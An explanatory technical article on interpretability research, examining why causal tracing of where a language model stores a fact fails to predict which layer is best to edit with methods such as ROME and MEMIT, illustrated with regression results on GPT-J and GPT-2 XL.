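# Why finding where a fact is stored does not tell you which layer to edit

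## What are causal tracing and knowledge editing, and why were they expected to agree?

Causal tracing estimates which of a language model's layers carry a particular fact the model learned in training, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Knowledge editing changes some of the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) so that the model gives a new answer for one fact and otherwise behaves as before. People want such edits so they can correct errors and keep a model up to date without retraining it.

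Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) linked the two techniques in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They traced facts to a band of layers, edited the weights there, and took the success of the edits as evidence that those layers store the facts. The reasoning is natural, since changing a record normally starts with finding it. Many later methods followed the same procedure, even though Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that a fact's tracing result is almost useless for predicting how well an edit at a given layer will work.

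### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model puts most of the probability on "Seattle". Researchers write this fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt supplies s and r, and the model has to supply o. The triple has a direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" counts as a different association, and changing both takes two edits.

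The models at issue are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 48 layers; GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, has 28. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to what was there before. For the token at position i, the vector after layer l is

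$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here a is the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP layer, which works on one token position at a time. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and usually credit this view of transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Because layers only add, the final vector at any position is the token's starting vector plus every attention and MLP output at that position, with no record of which layer contributed what.

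An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. Leaving out a normalization step, its output for an input x is

$$m = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,x)$$

The first matrix expands x into a longer list of activations. The second, called the output or down-projection matrix, shrinks that list back to the width of the residual stream. Most editing methods in this literature change the output matrix.

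The idea of looking for facts in feed-forward layers comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which pointed out that the formula above is nearly the formula of a lookup table. Each row of the first matrix can be treated as a key and the matching column of the second as a value. When the input resembles a key, the corresponding activation is high and the layer adds a large multiple of the matching value. To test this, the paper sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 training snippets that activated each key most. Graduate students then searched the snippets for patterns and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The evidence about values was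 weaker. In the upper layers, the token that a value most strongly promoted matched the actual next word of its key's top snippet in up to 3.5 percent of cases. This is far above chance (0.0004 percent) but leaves most values unexplained, and in the lower layers the match rate was close to zero.

Meng and colleagues adapted the memory idea. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for inspecting edits, describes the contrast as per-neuron versus per-layer. In the per-layer view, the key k is the whole list of activations, σ(W_in x), and the output matrix maps it to a value v = W_out k. At the last token of a subject's name, k represents the subject and v represents what the layer contributes about it. The matrix works as a linear associative memory, a concept from the 1970s, and adding a fact means changing the matrix so that it maps one particular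 k to a new v.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same model on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all the internal vectors. Hase and colleagues plot an example using the Space Needle prompt, where the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in this run.

In the noised run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need", "le") and lets the model continue. Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors, because weaker noise left too small a gap between the runs to measure anything. The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so the relation remains and only the building's identity is lost. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

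In the restored run the subject is noised as before, with one exception. At a chosen token t and layer ℓ, the experimenter overwrites the damaged vector with the one saved from the clean run, and the remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" climbs back, the restored vector must carry information about the fact that later layers can use. Hase and colleagues express the recovery as a fraction of what the noise destroyed:

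$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p(o_{true}\mid s_{noise}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o_{true}\mid s_{noise}, r)}{p(o_{true}\mid s, r) - p(o_{true}\mid s_{noise}, r)}$$

The symbol v with the subscript (t, ℓ) is the restored clean vector. An effect of 0 means that restoring the vector did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the full probability. If restoring a vector raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461 / 0.922, or one half. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. To get a single number per layer, Hase and colleagues take the largest effect across the tokens. Meng and colleagues use the numerator alone, which they call the indirect effect, and they call the denominator the total effect.

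The experimenter can restore the full residual stream at one point or only the output of an MLP layer. The full stream at layer 15 already contains everything the lower layers added, so a strong effect there does not show that layer 15 itself contributed the information. Restoring MLP outputs is more specific, but when Meng and colleagues restored just one, the effect was generally negligible. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over many layers, so they restored ten neighboring MLP outputs at once, from four layers below the chosen layer to five above. Hase and colleagues use a window of five by default. Restoring several layers together makes the location less precise. With a window of ten, the effect plotted at layer 17 is the combined effect of restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22.

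### ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on the per-layer view. Given a fact such as (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris) and a new object such as Rome, the method changes the output matrix of one MLP layer, called the edit layer.

ROME first computes the key, k*. It runs the model on the subject's name several times, each time with a different short random prefix, and averages the MLP activations at the name's last token. This average is a fairly stable representation of "Eiffel Tower" at that layer.

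ROME next finds the value, a vector v* that would make the model answer "Rome" if the MLP layer output it at the subject's last token. It searches for v* by gradient descent, without changing any weights. The search rewards a high probability of the new object across the prefixes and penalizes any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still describes the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The penalty doesn't fully prevent such changes in what the subject is, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. They give an example from a fine-tuning edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, after which the model described the island as a university campus.

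The last step writes the pair into the matrix. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that sends k* to v* exactly and disturbs the stored associations as little as possible in the least-squares sense. This problem has a closed solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying Ŵ by k* shows why the edit works. The first term gives the old output Wk*, the second gives the difference v* − Wk*, and the sum is v*. The correction is the product of one column and one row, which is what "rank-one" means. It changes the output for another key only to the extent that the key overlaps with C⁻¹k*. The matrix C summarizes which activations are common, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and its inverse makes the change smaller along directions that are common in ordinary text. An edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.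 Tracing is used to set the token position and the edit layer in ROME, but it plays no part in this algebra.

In GPT-2 XL that layer is 18, which Meng and colleagues chose as the center of the MLP tracing effect. Layer numbers can differ between papers because some count from zero and others from one. Benz and colleagues report layer 17 as ROME's default for GPT-2 XL in EasyEdit, a widely used editing library, and ROME's default for GPT-J is given as layer 5 in one paper and layer 6 in another.

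MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, start from a band of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, gradient descent finds the vector z that the residual stream should hold at the top of the band for the model to give the new answer. MEMIT then works upward through the band and, at each layer l, has the MLP supply a share of what is still missing:

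$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

L is the top layer of the band, and h^L is the current state there. Layer 3 therefore closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. After each step the method recomputes the activations, since a change in one layer affects the layers above it. The weight update minimizes the error over old and new associations together, so the new ones fit closely but not exactly. When MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the new object became more probable than the old one in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 50.2 percent for ROME applied 10,000 times in a row. For a single fact, as Hase and colleagues note, the two methods differ only in how many layers share the change. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edit a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They prefer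 MEMIT because earlier work reports that associations are spread over several layers.

Constrained fine-tuning uses an ordinary optimizer to adjust the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the new object becomes more probable. After every step, it clamps each weight to within a small ε of its original value to limit damage elsewhere. The method is not based on a theory of memory. Hase and colleagues also run a version on five adjacent layers. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used constrained fine-tuning as a baseline and chose its layer by trying many. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J they settled on layer 0, well below the layers that tracing had identified.

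### CounterFact and the three edit scores

Testing an edit requires facts with known answers and related questions about each fact. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset for this purpose, with 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects. In each record, the object that the edit inserts is false, and the unedited model usually gives it a low probability compared with the true one. This makes CounterFact harder than older tests, in which the model often gave the requested answer a high probability before any edit.

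One record concerns Gazi University, whose headquarters are in Ankara. The edit should make the model complete "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Glasgow". Two paraphrase prompts reword this, for instance as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Each record also has ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the true answer, such as the Turkish Historical Society, which the model should still place in Ankara. The dataset uses closely related subjects because an imprecise edit is most likely to affect them. Other prompts elicit free-form text, to check whether the model writes about the university as if it were in Glasgow.

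Meng and colleagues mostly count successes: how often the new object is more probable than the old one, or, for the neighbors, less probable. Hase and colleagues replace the counts with scores between 0 and 1 that make individual facts comparable. Write p for the probability before the edit and p* for the probability after it. The rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

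$$\text{rewrite} = \frac{p^*(o_{false}\mid s, r) - p(o_{false}\mid s, r)}{1 - p(o_{false}\mid s, r)}$$

If "Glasgow" went from 0.01 to 0.505, the score would be 0.5. The paraphrase score is the same quantity with a reworded relation r′ in the prompt, averaged over the available rewordings:

$$\text{paraphrase} = \frac{p^*(o_{false}\mid s, r') - p(o_{false}\mid s, r')}{1 - p(o_{false}\mid s, r')}$$

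The neighborhood score uses a similar subject s′ and starts from 1, subtracting for any movement in either direction:

$$\text{neighborhood} = 1 - \frac{|p^*(o_{false}\mid s', r) - p(o_{false}\mid s', r)|}{0.5 + |p(o_{false}\mid s', r) - 0.5|}$$

The denominator is the farthest the probability could have moved. A probability of 0.1, for example, could move by at most 0.9, which is 0.5 + 0.4. A neighborhood score of 1 means that the edit did not change the neighbor's probability.

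A high rewrite score alone shows little, since a model that outputs "Glasgow" after every prompt would also get one. An edit therefore has to do well on all three.

### The original case for agreement

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to about 8.5 percent, a loss they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream vector had a strong effect in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where restoring the vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

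They then asked which components produced this early concentration. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers at the last subject token recovered the most, 6.6 points on average, when the window was centered on the 17th layer. Restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where its effect peaked around the 32nd layer.

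A further experiment restored a clean vector as before but froze the MLP outputs at that token in their noised state, so that the restored information could not pass through them. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention produced no such change. So the early vectors for "Space Needle" seem to lead to "Seattle" only after the middle MLP layers have transformed them, and that transformation is complete by the higher layers. This experiment is better evidence for the MLP layers' role than the average effects alone, because it tests a particular route through the network.

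These results led Meng and colleagues to hypothesize that the middle MLP layers store facts and that the model retrieves them while processing the subject's last token. Under this hypothesis, the outputs of those layers add up, and attention in later layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any fact could equally well be stored in any one of the middle MLP layers.

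If the hypothesis is right, writing a new association at the traced place should change the fact properly, even when the prompt is reworded, and writing it elsewhere should work less well. Meng and colleagues tested this by using ROME to edit GPT-2 XL at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the last subject token. At that token, edits in the middle layers generalized best to other prompts and affected neighboring subjects least. Generalization peaked at the 18th layer, next to the peak in the MLP trace. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

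ROME at layer 18 also beat the fine-tuning baselines on 7,500 CounterFact records. The table gives success percentages on Meng and colleagues' counting measures.

| Method (GPT-2 XL) | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

All three methods change the answer to the original prompt, but plain fine-tuning also damages answers about neighboring subjects, and the constrained version often fails when the prompt is reworded. Constrained fine-tuning of the attention weights at layer 33, near the attention peak, had a similar problem. The model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but described it as a symbol of France when asked what it was. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome.

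Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". The MEMIT paper makes the same argument for GPT-J. Meng and colleagues chose to edit layers 3 to 8 because disabling the MLPs in those layers made the most difference in the freezing experiment. They then tried five sets of edit layers. A set of late layers with low tracing effects did considerably worse than the others, and they took this as confirming the importance of the causal analysis.

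*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes causal tracing as a common way to choose which MLP layers to edit, based on the assumption that the components a model uses to recall a fact are also effective places to edit it. *Moir* (2026) applies this strategy to six model configurations, using MEMIT to edit the run of adjacent layers with the largest summed tracing effect in each. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 2 to 8.

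The sweep supports the choice of token position and shows that the middle layers of GPT-2 XL are good places for ROME to edit. It is weaker evidence about individual facts because it is a layer-average comparison, which matches the curve of mean tracing effects over layers with the curve of mean editing success. These averages hide a good deal of variation between facts. In the trace by Meng and colleagues, the best MLP window for each fact brought the probability of the right answer back to 23.6 percent on average, whereas the best single location for all the facts brought it back to only 15.0 percent. The two figures would be equal if every fact peaked in the same place. The 2022 papers did not make a fact-level comparison, which would test whether the facts with larger tracing effects at a given layer are the ones that ROME edits more successfully there.

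## Does tracing a fact predict how well an edit at that layer works?

In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts and found almost no relationship. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Peter Hase explained how the question came up. His group had replicated the tracing experiments but noticed that about 20 percent of facts seemed to sit in later MLP layers than the ones ROME and MEMIT edit. Editing those facts at late layers and the rest at early layers looked like an easy way to improve the methods, but early layers gave better results than late ones regardless of where tracing located the fact.

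### The experiment on GPT-J

Hase and colleagues began with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only the facts already stored in GPT-J, since a fact that isn't stored has no location to find. They counted a fact as stored if the correct object appeared in the first 36 tokens GPT-J generated after the prompt. This left 652 facts, or 32.6 percent of the sample.

They traced each of these facts with their default window of five MLP layers. Separately, they used ROME to give each fact a false object, for example moving the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They repeated every edit at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. Layers are numbered from one, so layer 28 is the last. For each of the 5,868 edits, they paired the rewrite score with the tracing effect of the same fact at the same layer.

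The editing methods use layers 4 to 9 (numbered 3 to 8 in the MEMIT paper by Meng and colleagues). Many of the 652 facts traced to layers outside that range, some to layers 1 to 3 and others to layers 16 to 20. Yet ROME at layer 6 reached an average rewrite score of 99 percent over all the facts, so it can have failed on only a few of those that traced elsewhere. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer other than the one where the tracing effect peaks.

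At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change there. Under the storage hypothesis, they should be easier to change. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

With 652 facts, the 95 percent confidence interval around the layer 6 correlation of −0.13 runs from about −0.20 to −0.05, so the sample is large enough to rule out even a weak positive correlation. The minus sign probably means little, because the layer 6 correlation was −0.006 when Hase and colleagues used the unscaled measures from Meng and colleagues and took the tracing effect only at the subject's last token. In the AXRP interview, Hase estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the people he had talked to about the result were surprised by it. The rest had never expected language models to store information in specific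 places.

### What the three regressions test

Hase and colleagues fitted three regressions to the rewrite scores to measure how much tracing matters compared with the choice of layer, which correlations at single layers don't show. They compared the regressions by R², the share of the variation in the scores that each accounts for.

The tracing-only regression predicts an edit's score from its tracing effect, without including the edited layer as a variable. It pools all the facts and layers, so it could detect a relationship between tracing effect and edit score either across facts at one layer or across layers on average. Its R² was 0.016, so tracing effect explained 1.6% of the variance in edit scores.

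The layer-only regression does not use tracing results. Hase and colleagues treated the layer as a category, so the prediction for any edit at layer 9 is the average score of all edits at layer 9. The regression's R² was 0.947.

The combined regression fits a separate straight line at each layer:

$$\text{score}_{f,\ell} = \alpha_\ell + \beta_\ell \cdot \text{trace}_{f,\ell} + \text{error}$$

Here f is the fact and ℓ the edit layer. The intercept α captures average differences between layers, and the slope β captures whether facts with larger tracing effects at a layer get better scores there. Adding the tracing effect to the layer-only regression therefore tests whether it explains differences between facts edited at the same layer. It raised R² by 0.001, to 0.948.

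Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing explains 0.1 percent of the variation in edit success once the layer is known. Measuring against the total variation is a little harsh, because the layer already accounts for nearly all of it. Tracing explains 0.001 of the remaining 0.053, or about 2 percent. The gain is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), so it may be real, but it is far too small to help anyone choose a layer. The relationship isn't always in the predicted direction either, since the slope can be negative, as at layer 6.

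### What the 0.947 measures

Hase and colleagues report that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at eight of the nine layers, all but the last. The choice among those eight therefore can't account for much of an edit's success, even though their R² of 0.947 for the edit layer suggests that choosing the right layer is nearly all that matters.

A calculation from the published numbers resolves this. Besides R², Hase and colleagues give the root mean squared error of the layer-only regression, which is 0.073. Squaring it gives the variance that remains within layers, about 0.0053. This is the 5.3 percent that the layer leaves unexplained, so the total variance is

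$$\frac{0.073^2}{1 - 0.947} \approx 0.100$$

and about 0.095 of it lies between layers. The tracing-only regression, with an error of 0.315 and an R² of 0.016, gives nearly the same total (0.101).

Now suppose that eight layers have an average score of 0.98 and the ninth has an average of 0. With equal numbers of edits at each layer, the variance between layers is

$$\tfrac{8}{9} \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} \cdot 0.98^2 \approx 0.095$$

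which matches. One failing layer is enough to produce the whole figure. Differences among the other eight can't contribute much, because averages that all lie between 0.96 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.0004. Almost all of the 0.947 must then come from the contrast between layer 28 and the rest, and "edit layer" in this regression means little more than "not the last layer".

The published mean absolute errors roughly fit this pattern. If the scores fall into two clusters like this, a prediction that ignores the layer should miss by about 0.19 on average. The tracing-only regression, which predicts nearly the same score for every edit, missed by 0.206. The calculation assumes that the regression included all nine layers. If it left out layer 6, the implied average at layer 28 rises from about 0 to about 0.05, which doesn't change the conclusion. Readers can check the implied average against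 the paper's plot of average rewrite scores by layer.

ROME fails at the last layer because it relies on later attention to carry the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt, and no attention follows the last MLP layer. Unless the prompt ends with the subject, the new value never reaches the answer. This would happen wherever the model stored the fact, so the failure is not evidence about storage.

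For ROME's rewrite scores, the comparison between 0.947 and 0.016 therefore mostly shows that one of the nine layers, layer 28, could not have worked. Hase and colleagues present it as showing that the edit layer matters far more than the tracing effect. Rerunning the comparison without layer 28 would be fairer and take little compute. For these 652 facts, editing at eight layers took about eight hours on one graphics card, and tracing took about twelve. The finding that tracing fails to predict edit success rests on the correlations within layers and on the small gain from adding the tracing effect, so it does not depend on the 0.947.

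### Could the high scores hide a relationship?

The high scores also make it hard to tell whether tracing predicts how difficult a fact is to edit. When nearly every edit scores close to 1, facts that are easy to change and facts that are hard to change get almost the same score. The layer-only regression was off by only 0.02 on average, so there was very little variation within layers for tracing to explain.

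This ceiling comes partly from how Hase and colleagues tuned the editors. They tuned each one on 100 CounterFact facts, at layer 6 for GPT-J, so that its rewrite score was high but no more than 99 percent, though they note that the methods can easily exceed that. Scores would have varied more with a weaker editor or one that stopped its search early.

The paraphrase score is a better place to look for a hidden relationship. CounterFact makes its paraphrase prompts harder by putting an unrelated sentence before the reworded prompt, and many edits that work on the original prompt do not carry over completely. For ROME's paraphrase scores, the R² was 0.279 from the edit layer, 0.001 from the tracing effect and 0.303 from both. The layer leaves about 72 percent of the variation unexplained, so tracing could still explain much more. Adding it raises the R² by only 0.024, or about 3 percent of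 the unexplained variation. If all of that increase came from equally strong relationships at every layer, each would be a correlation of roughly 0.18 in size.

The ceiling hid some of the relationship, but not much, and the hidden part may not support the prediction. R² doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. Hase and colleagues plot the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighborhood scores against the tracing effect, and for ROME they describe the relationship as somewhat negative at most layers. On this evidence, someone who chose facts to edit at a layer because tracing located them there would do slightly worse than someone who chose at random.

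Neither the edit layer (0.011) nor the tracing effect (0.003) predicts ROME's neighborhood score, which measures how well an edit leaves similar subjects unchanged. Together they reach only 0.015.

Which layer is best to edit depends partly on how much weight one gives to each kind of failure. To estimate essence drift, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write five short continuations of a prompt such as "Gazi University is a" for each subject, then measured how much less probable the edit made this text. Edits at later layers generally did less damage by this measure, whereas the other scores mostly favored earlier layers. When they averaged all four scores, the differences between layers shrank and the best results moved toward the middle of the model.

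The published regressions include a baseline for each layer but not for each fact. Some facts may be hard to edit and also have large tracing effects at every layer, for instance because the model associates the subject very strongly with the true answer. That pattern could hide a tendency for each fact to be easiest to edit at the layer where its tracing effect is largest. Adding a baseline for each fact would remove this problem. It could hardly change the result for rewrite scores, since ROME changes nearly every fact at nearly every layer, but it might change the result for paraphrase scores.

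### Other editors, another dataset and GPT-2 XL

The choice of ROME might have affected the result, because ROME edits a single layer while the tracing test restores five at once. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with MEMIT on five layers and with constrained fine-tuning on one layer and on five. A five-layer edit can cover exactly the layers that the tracing test restored. The table gives the R² of each regression for GPT-J.

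| Editor | Rewrite: layer | Rewrite: tracing | Rewrite: both | Paraphrase: layer | Paraphrase: tracing | Paraphrase: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, 5 layers | 0.677 | 0.024 | 0.678 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.269 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.063 |
| Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 0.775 | 0.055 | 0.777 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.038 |

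Matching the layers did not help. Tracing added 0.001 to the rewrite R² for MEMIT, the same as for ROME, and 0.002 for both kinds of fine-tuning. Tracing had more room to improve the prediction for these three editors, because the layer alone leaves between 22 and 32 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 5 percent for ROME.

The fine-tuning rows also show why the combined regression is necessary. On its own, the tracing effect accounts for 6.2 percent of the variation in the rewrite scores of single-layer fine-tuning, a small share but about four times the figure for ROME. Once the layer is in the regression, the tracing effect adds only 0.2 percent. Nearly all the variation it had predicted was between layers rather than between facts.

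Fine-tuning also isn't limited at the last layer the way ROME is, because the optimizer can raise the new answer's probability in any way, including by changing what the edited matrix does at the prompt's last token, where the answer is computed. Fine-tuning's layer R² of about 0.76 probably reflects something other than a single layer where edits can't work, although the published regressions don't show which layers are responsible.

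Hase and colleagues also used zsRE, a dataset of natural questions and answers from earlier editing papers. With ROME on GPT-J, the edit layer alone had an R² of 0.795, and the tracing effect alone had an R² of 0.042. The layer-only regression had an error of 0.158, and squaring it gives a variance within layers of about 0.025, nearly five times as large as on CounterFact. Tracing therefore had more variance to explain, but the plots for individual layers still show relationships near zero. The variance between layers was about 0.097, almost the same as on CounterFact, and a single layer where edits fail could again account for it.

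GPT-2 XL matters here because Meng and colleagues developed their account of fact storage on it. Hase and colleagues edited it at 14 layers from 1 to 48, including ROME's default of 18, and widened the tracing window to ten layers, as in the original work. Depending on the editing method, the layer alone explained 49 to 70 percent of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this by at most half a percentage point. Tracing an individual fact was no more useful for predicting edit success in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-J.

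Hase and colleagues also tried a wider tracing window on GPT-J and a different way of locating facts, and they looked separately at facts with concentrated tracing effects. None of these changes usefully predicted how well an edit would work. They found a somewhat stronger link only after redesigning the editing task to resemble the tracing test, and even then tracing added about 3 percentage points.

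They tested short English prompts about a fixed set of relations, in two models with at most 6 billion parameters, and they warn that the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### How the averages can agree when the facts do not

Meng and colleagues found a match between average tracing effects and average editing success in GPT-2 XL. That finding and the results of Hase and colleagues can both be true of the same model, although they seem to contradict each other. The table below uses invented numbers for four facts and three layers. Each cell gives the tracing effect, then the edit score.

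| Fact | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0, 0.7 |
| B | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.0, 0.5 |
| C | 0.0, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.7 |
| D | 0.0, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Average | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.6 |

Going by the averages in the bottom row, the layers fall in the same order for tracing effect and edit success, with the middle layer highest, the late layer second and the early layer last. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that tracing predicts edit success very well.

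Within each layer's column, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score is exactly zero. At the middle layer, for example, facts A and B have a tracing effect of 0.7 and facts C and D have 0.1, but both pairs have an average edit score of 0.8. Fitting the three regressions to these twelve pairs of numbers gives an R² of 0.15 from tracing alone, 0.61 from the layer alone and 0.61 from both.

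Facts C and D resemble the ones that puzzled Hase's group. Their traces peak at the late layer, yet edits to them work best at the middle layer. Choosing the layer for each fact from its own trace would move these two edits to the late layer, lowering C's score from 0.9 to 0.7 and D's from 0.7 to 0.5. You would get the best possible result by using the average trace to choose a single layer for all four facts.

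The example shows that the two findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that the comparison of averages is reliable. Although GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, the comparison has few independent data points because neighboring layers have similar averages, partly because the tracing test restores ten of them together. The two averages form smooth curves that peak at roughly the same layers, which can happen for reasons unrelated to storage. For example, both procedures act at the subject's last token and depend on attention in later layers to carry the result to the end of the prompt. Fewer attention layers remain toward the top of the model, which should weaken both the tracing effect at that token and the edits, whichever layers hold the facts.

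Hase and colleagues write in their 2023 abstract that tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit, and Benz and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that the most effective layer is largely unrelated to the traced one. Both statements fit the evidence about individual facts but are too strong for averages across facts, which the regressions were not designed to test. ROME's default layer in GPT-J came from averaged tracing and works well, although most other layers also work well when measured by the rewrite score.

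Current methods that still rely on tracing generally average the results over many facts. *Moir*, for instance, chooses each model's layers using an average over 100 CounterFact prompts. This procedure depends on whether the average tracing curve resembles the average editing curve in the model being edited, so a zero correlation across individual facts doesn't undermine it. How closely the two curves match varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

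## Does the link return when the edit is made to resemble the tracing test?

The weak relationship between tracing and editing might come from a mismatch between the two procedures. Causal tracing restores a true answer on a noised prompt, while ordinary editing installs a false answer on a clean one. How well a layer restores "Spain" may be unrelated to how easily an edit there can produce "Sweden". Hase and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating their regressions on four more editing tasks that resemble the tracing test more closely than ordinary editing does.

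### Five editing tasks

All five tasks use the same kind of prompt, for example "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J completes with "Spain".

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Target answer | Goal for its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | clean | Sweden | raise |
| Tracing Reversal | clean | GPT-J's answer to the noised prompt | raise |
| Fact Erasure | clean | Spain | lower |
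| Fact Amplification | clean | Spain | raise |
| Fact Forcing | noised | Spain | raise |

Error Injection is the ordinary editing task used in the main regressions. Tracing Reversal uses the model's answer under noise in the tracing test as its target. If noise on the subject made GPT-J answer "France", the edit would try to make it answer "France" to the clean prompt. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain" without specifying a replacement. Fact Amplification raises the probability of an answer the model already gives, which is possible because GPT-J's probability for a correct answer is often well below 1.

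Fact Forcing has the same input, target and goal as causal tracing. The only difference is that it changes the model's weights, whereas tracing copies a saved vector into a single run. The rewrite score for this task and the tracing effect both measure how much the probability of "Spain" rises on the noised prompt. The rewrite score divides that rise by the gap between the noised probability and 1, while the tracing effect divides it by the gap between the noised and clean probabilities.

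Fact Erasure needs a different formula because its goal is to lower the probability of the true answer. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) gives the formula as 1 − p*/p, where p and p* are that probability before and after the edit. An edit that cuts the probability of "Spain" from 0.40 to 0.04 would score 0.9.

There is reason to expect a link in Fact Forcing, because a large tracing effect means that at least one good solution exists at the restored layers. Suppose that restoring the clean MLP outputs of five layers at one token raises the probability of "Spain" from 0.05 to 0.40 on the noised prompt. An edit that made those layers produce the same outputs from the noised input would achieve the same rise. This holds only approximately for a real edit, because a weight change acts at every token and constrained fine-tuning limits its size. A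 small tracing effect doesn't rule out a good solution, since an optimizer can find vectors that the clean run never produced. The argument fails for Error Injection, because the clean outputs lead to "Spain" and the edit must produce "Sweden".

### How much tracing adds in each task

Each cell of the table gives two R² values for GPT-J's rewrite scores, the first with the edit layer alone and the second with the tracing effect added.

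| Task | ROME | MEMIT, 5 layers | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.947 → 0.948 | 0.677 → 0.678 | 0.756 → 0.758 | 0.775 → 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 → 0.310 | 0.212 → 0.218 | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.751 → 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.857 → 0.858 | 0.925 → 0.925 | 0.643 → 0.646 | 0.698 → 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 → 0.880 | 0.905 → 0.906 | 0.383 → 0.393 | 0.424 → 0.436 |
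| Fact Forcing | 0.422 → 0.425 | 0.345 → 0.354 | 0.697 → 0.724 | 0.634 → 0.666 |

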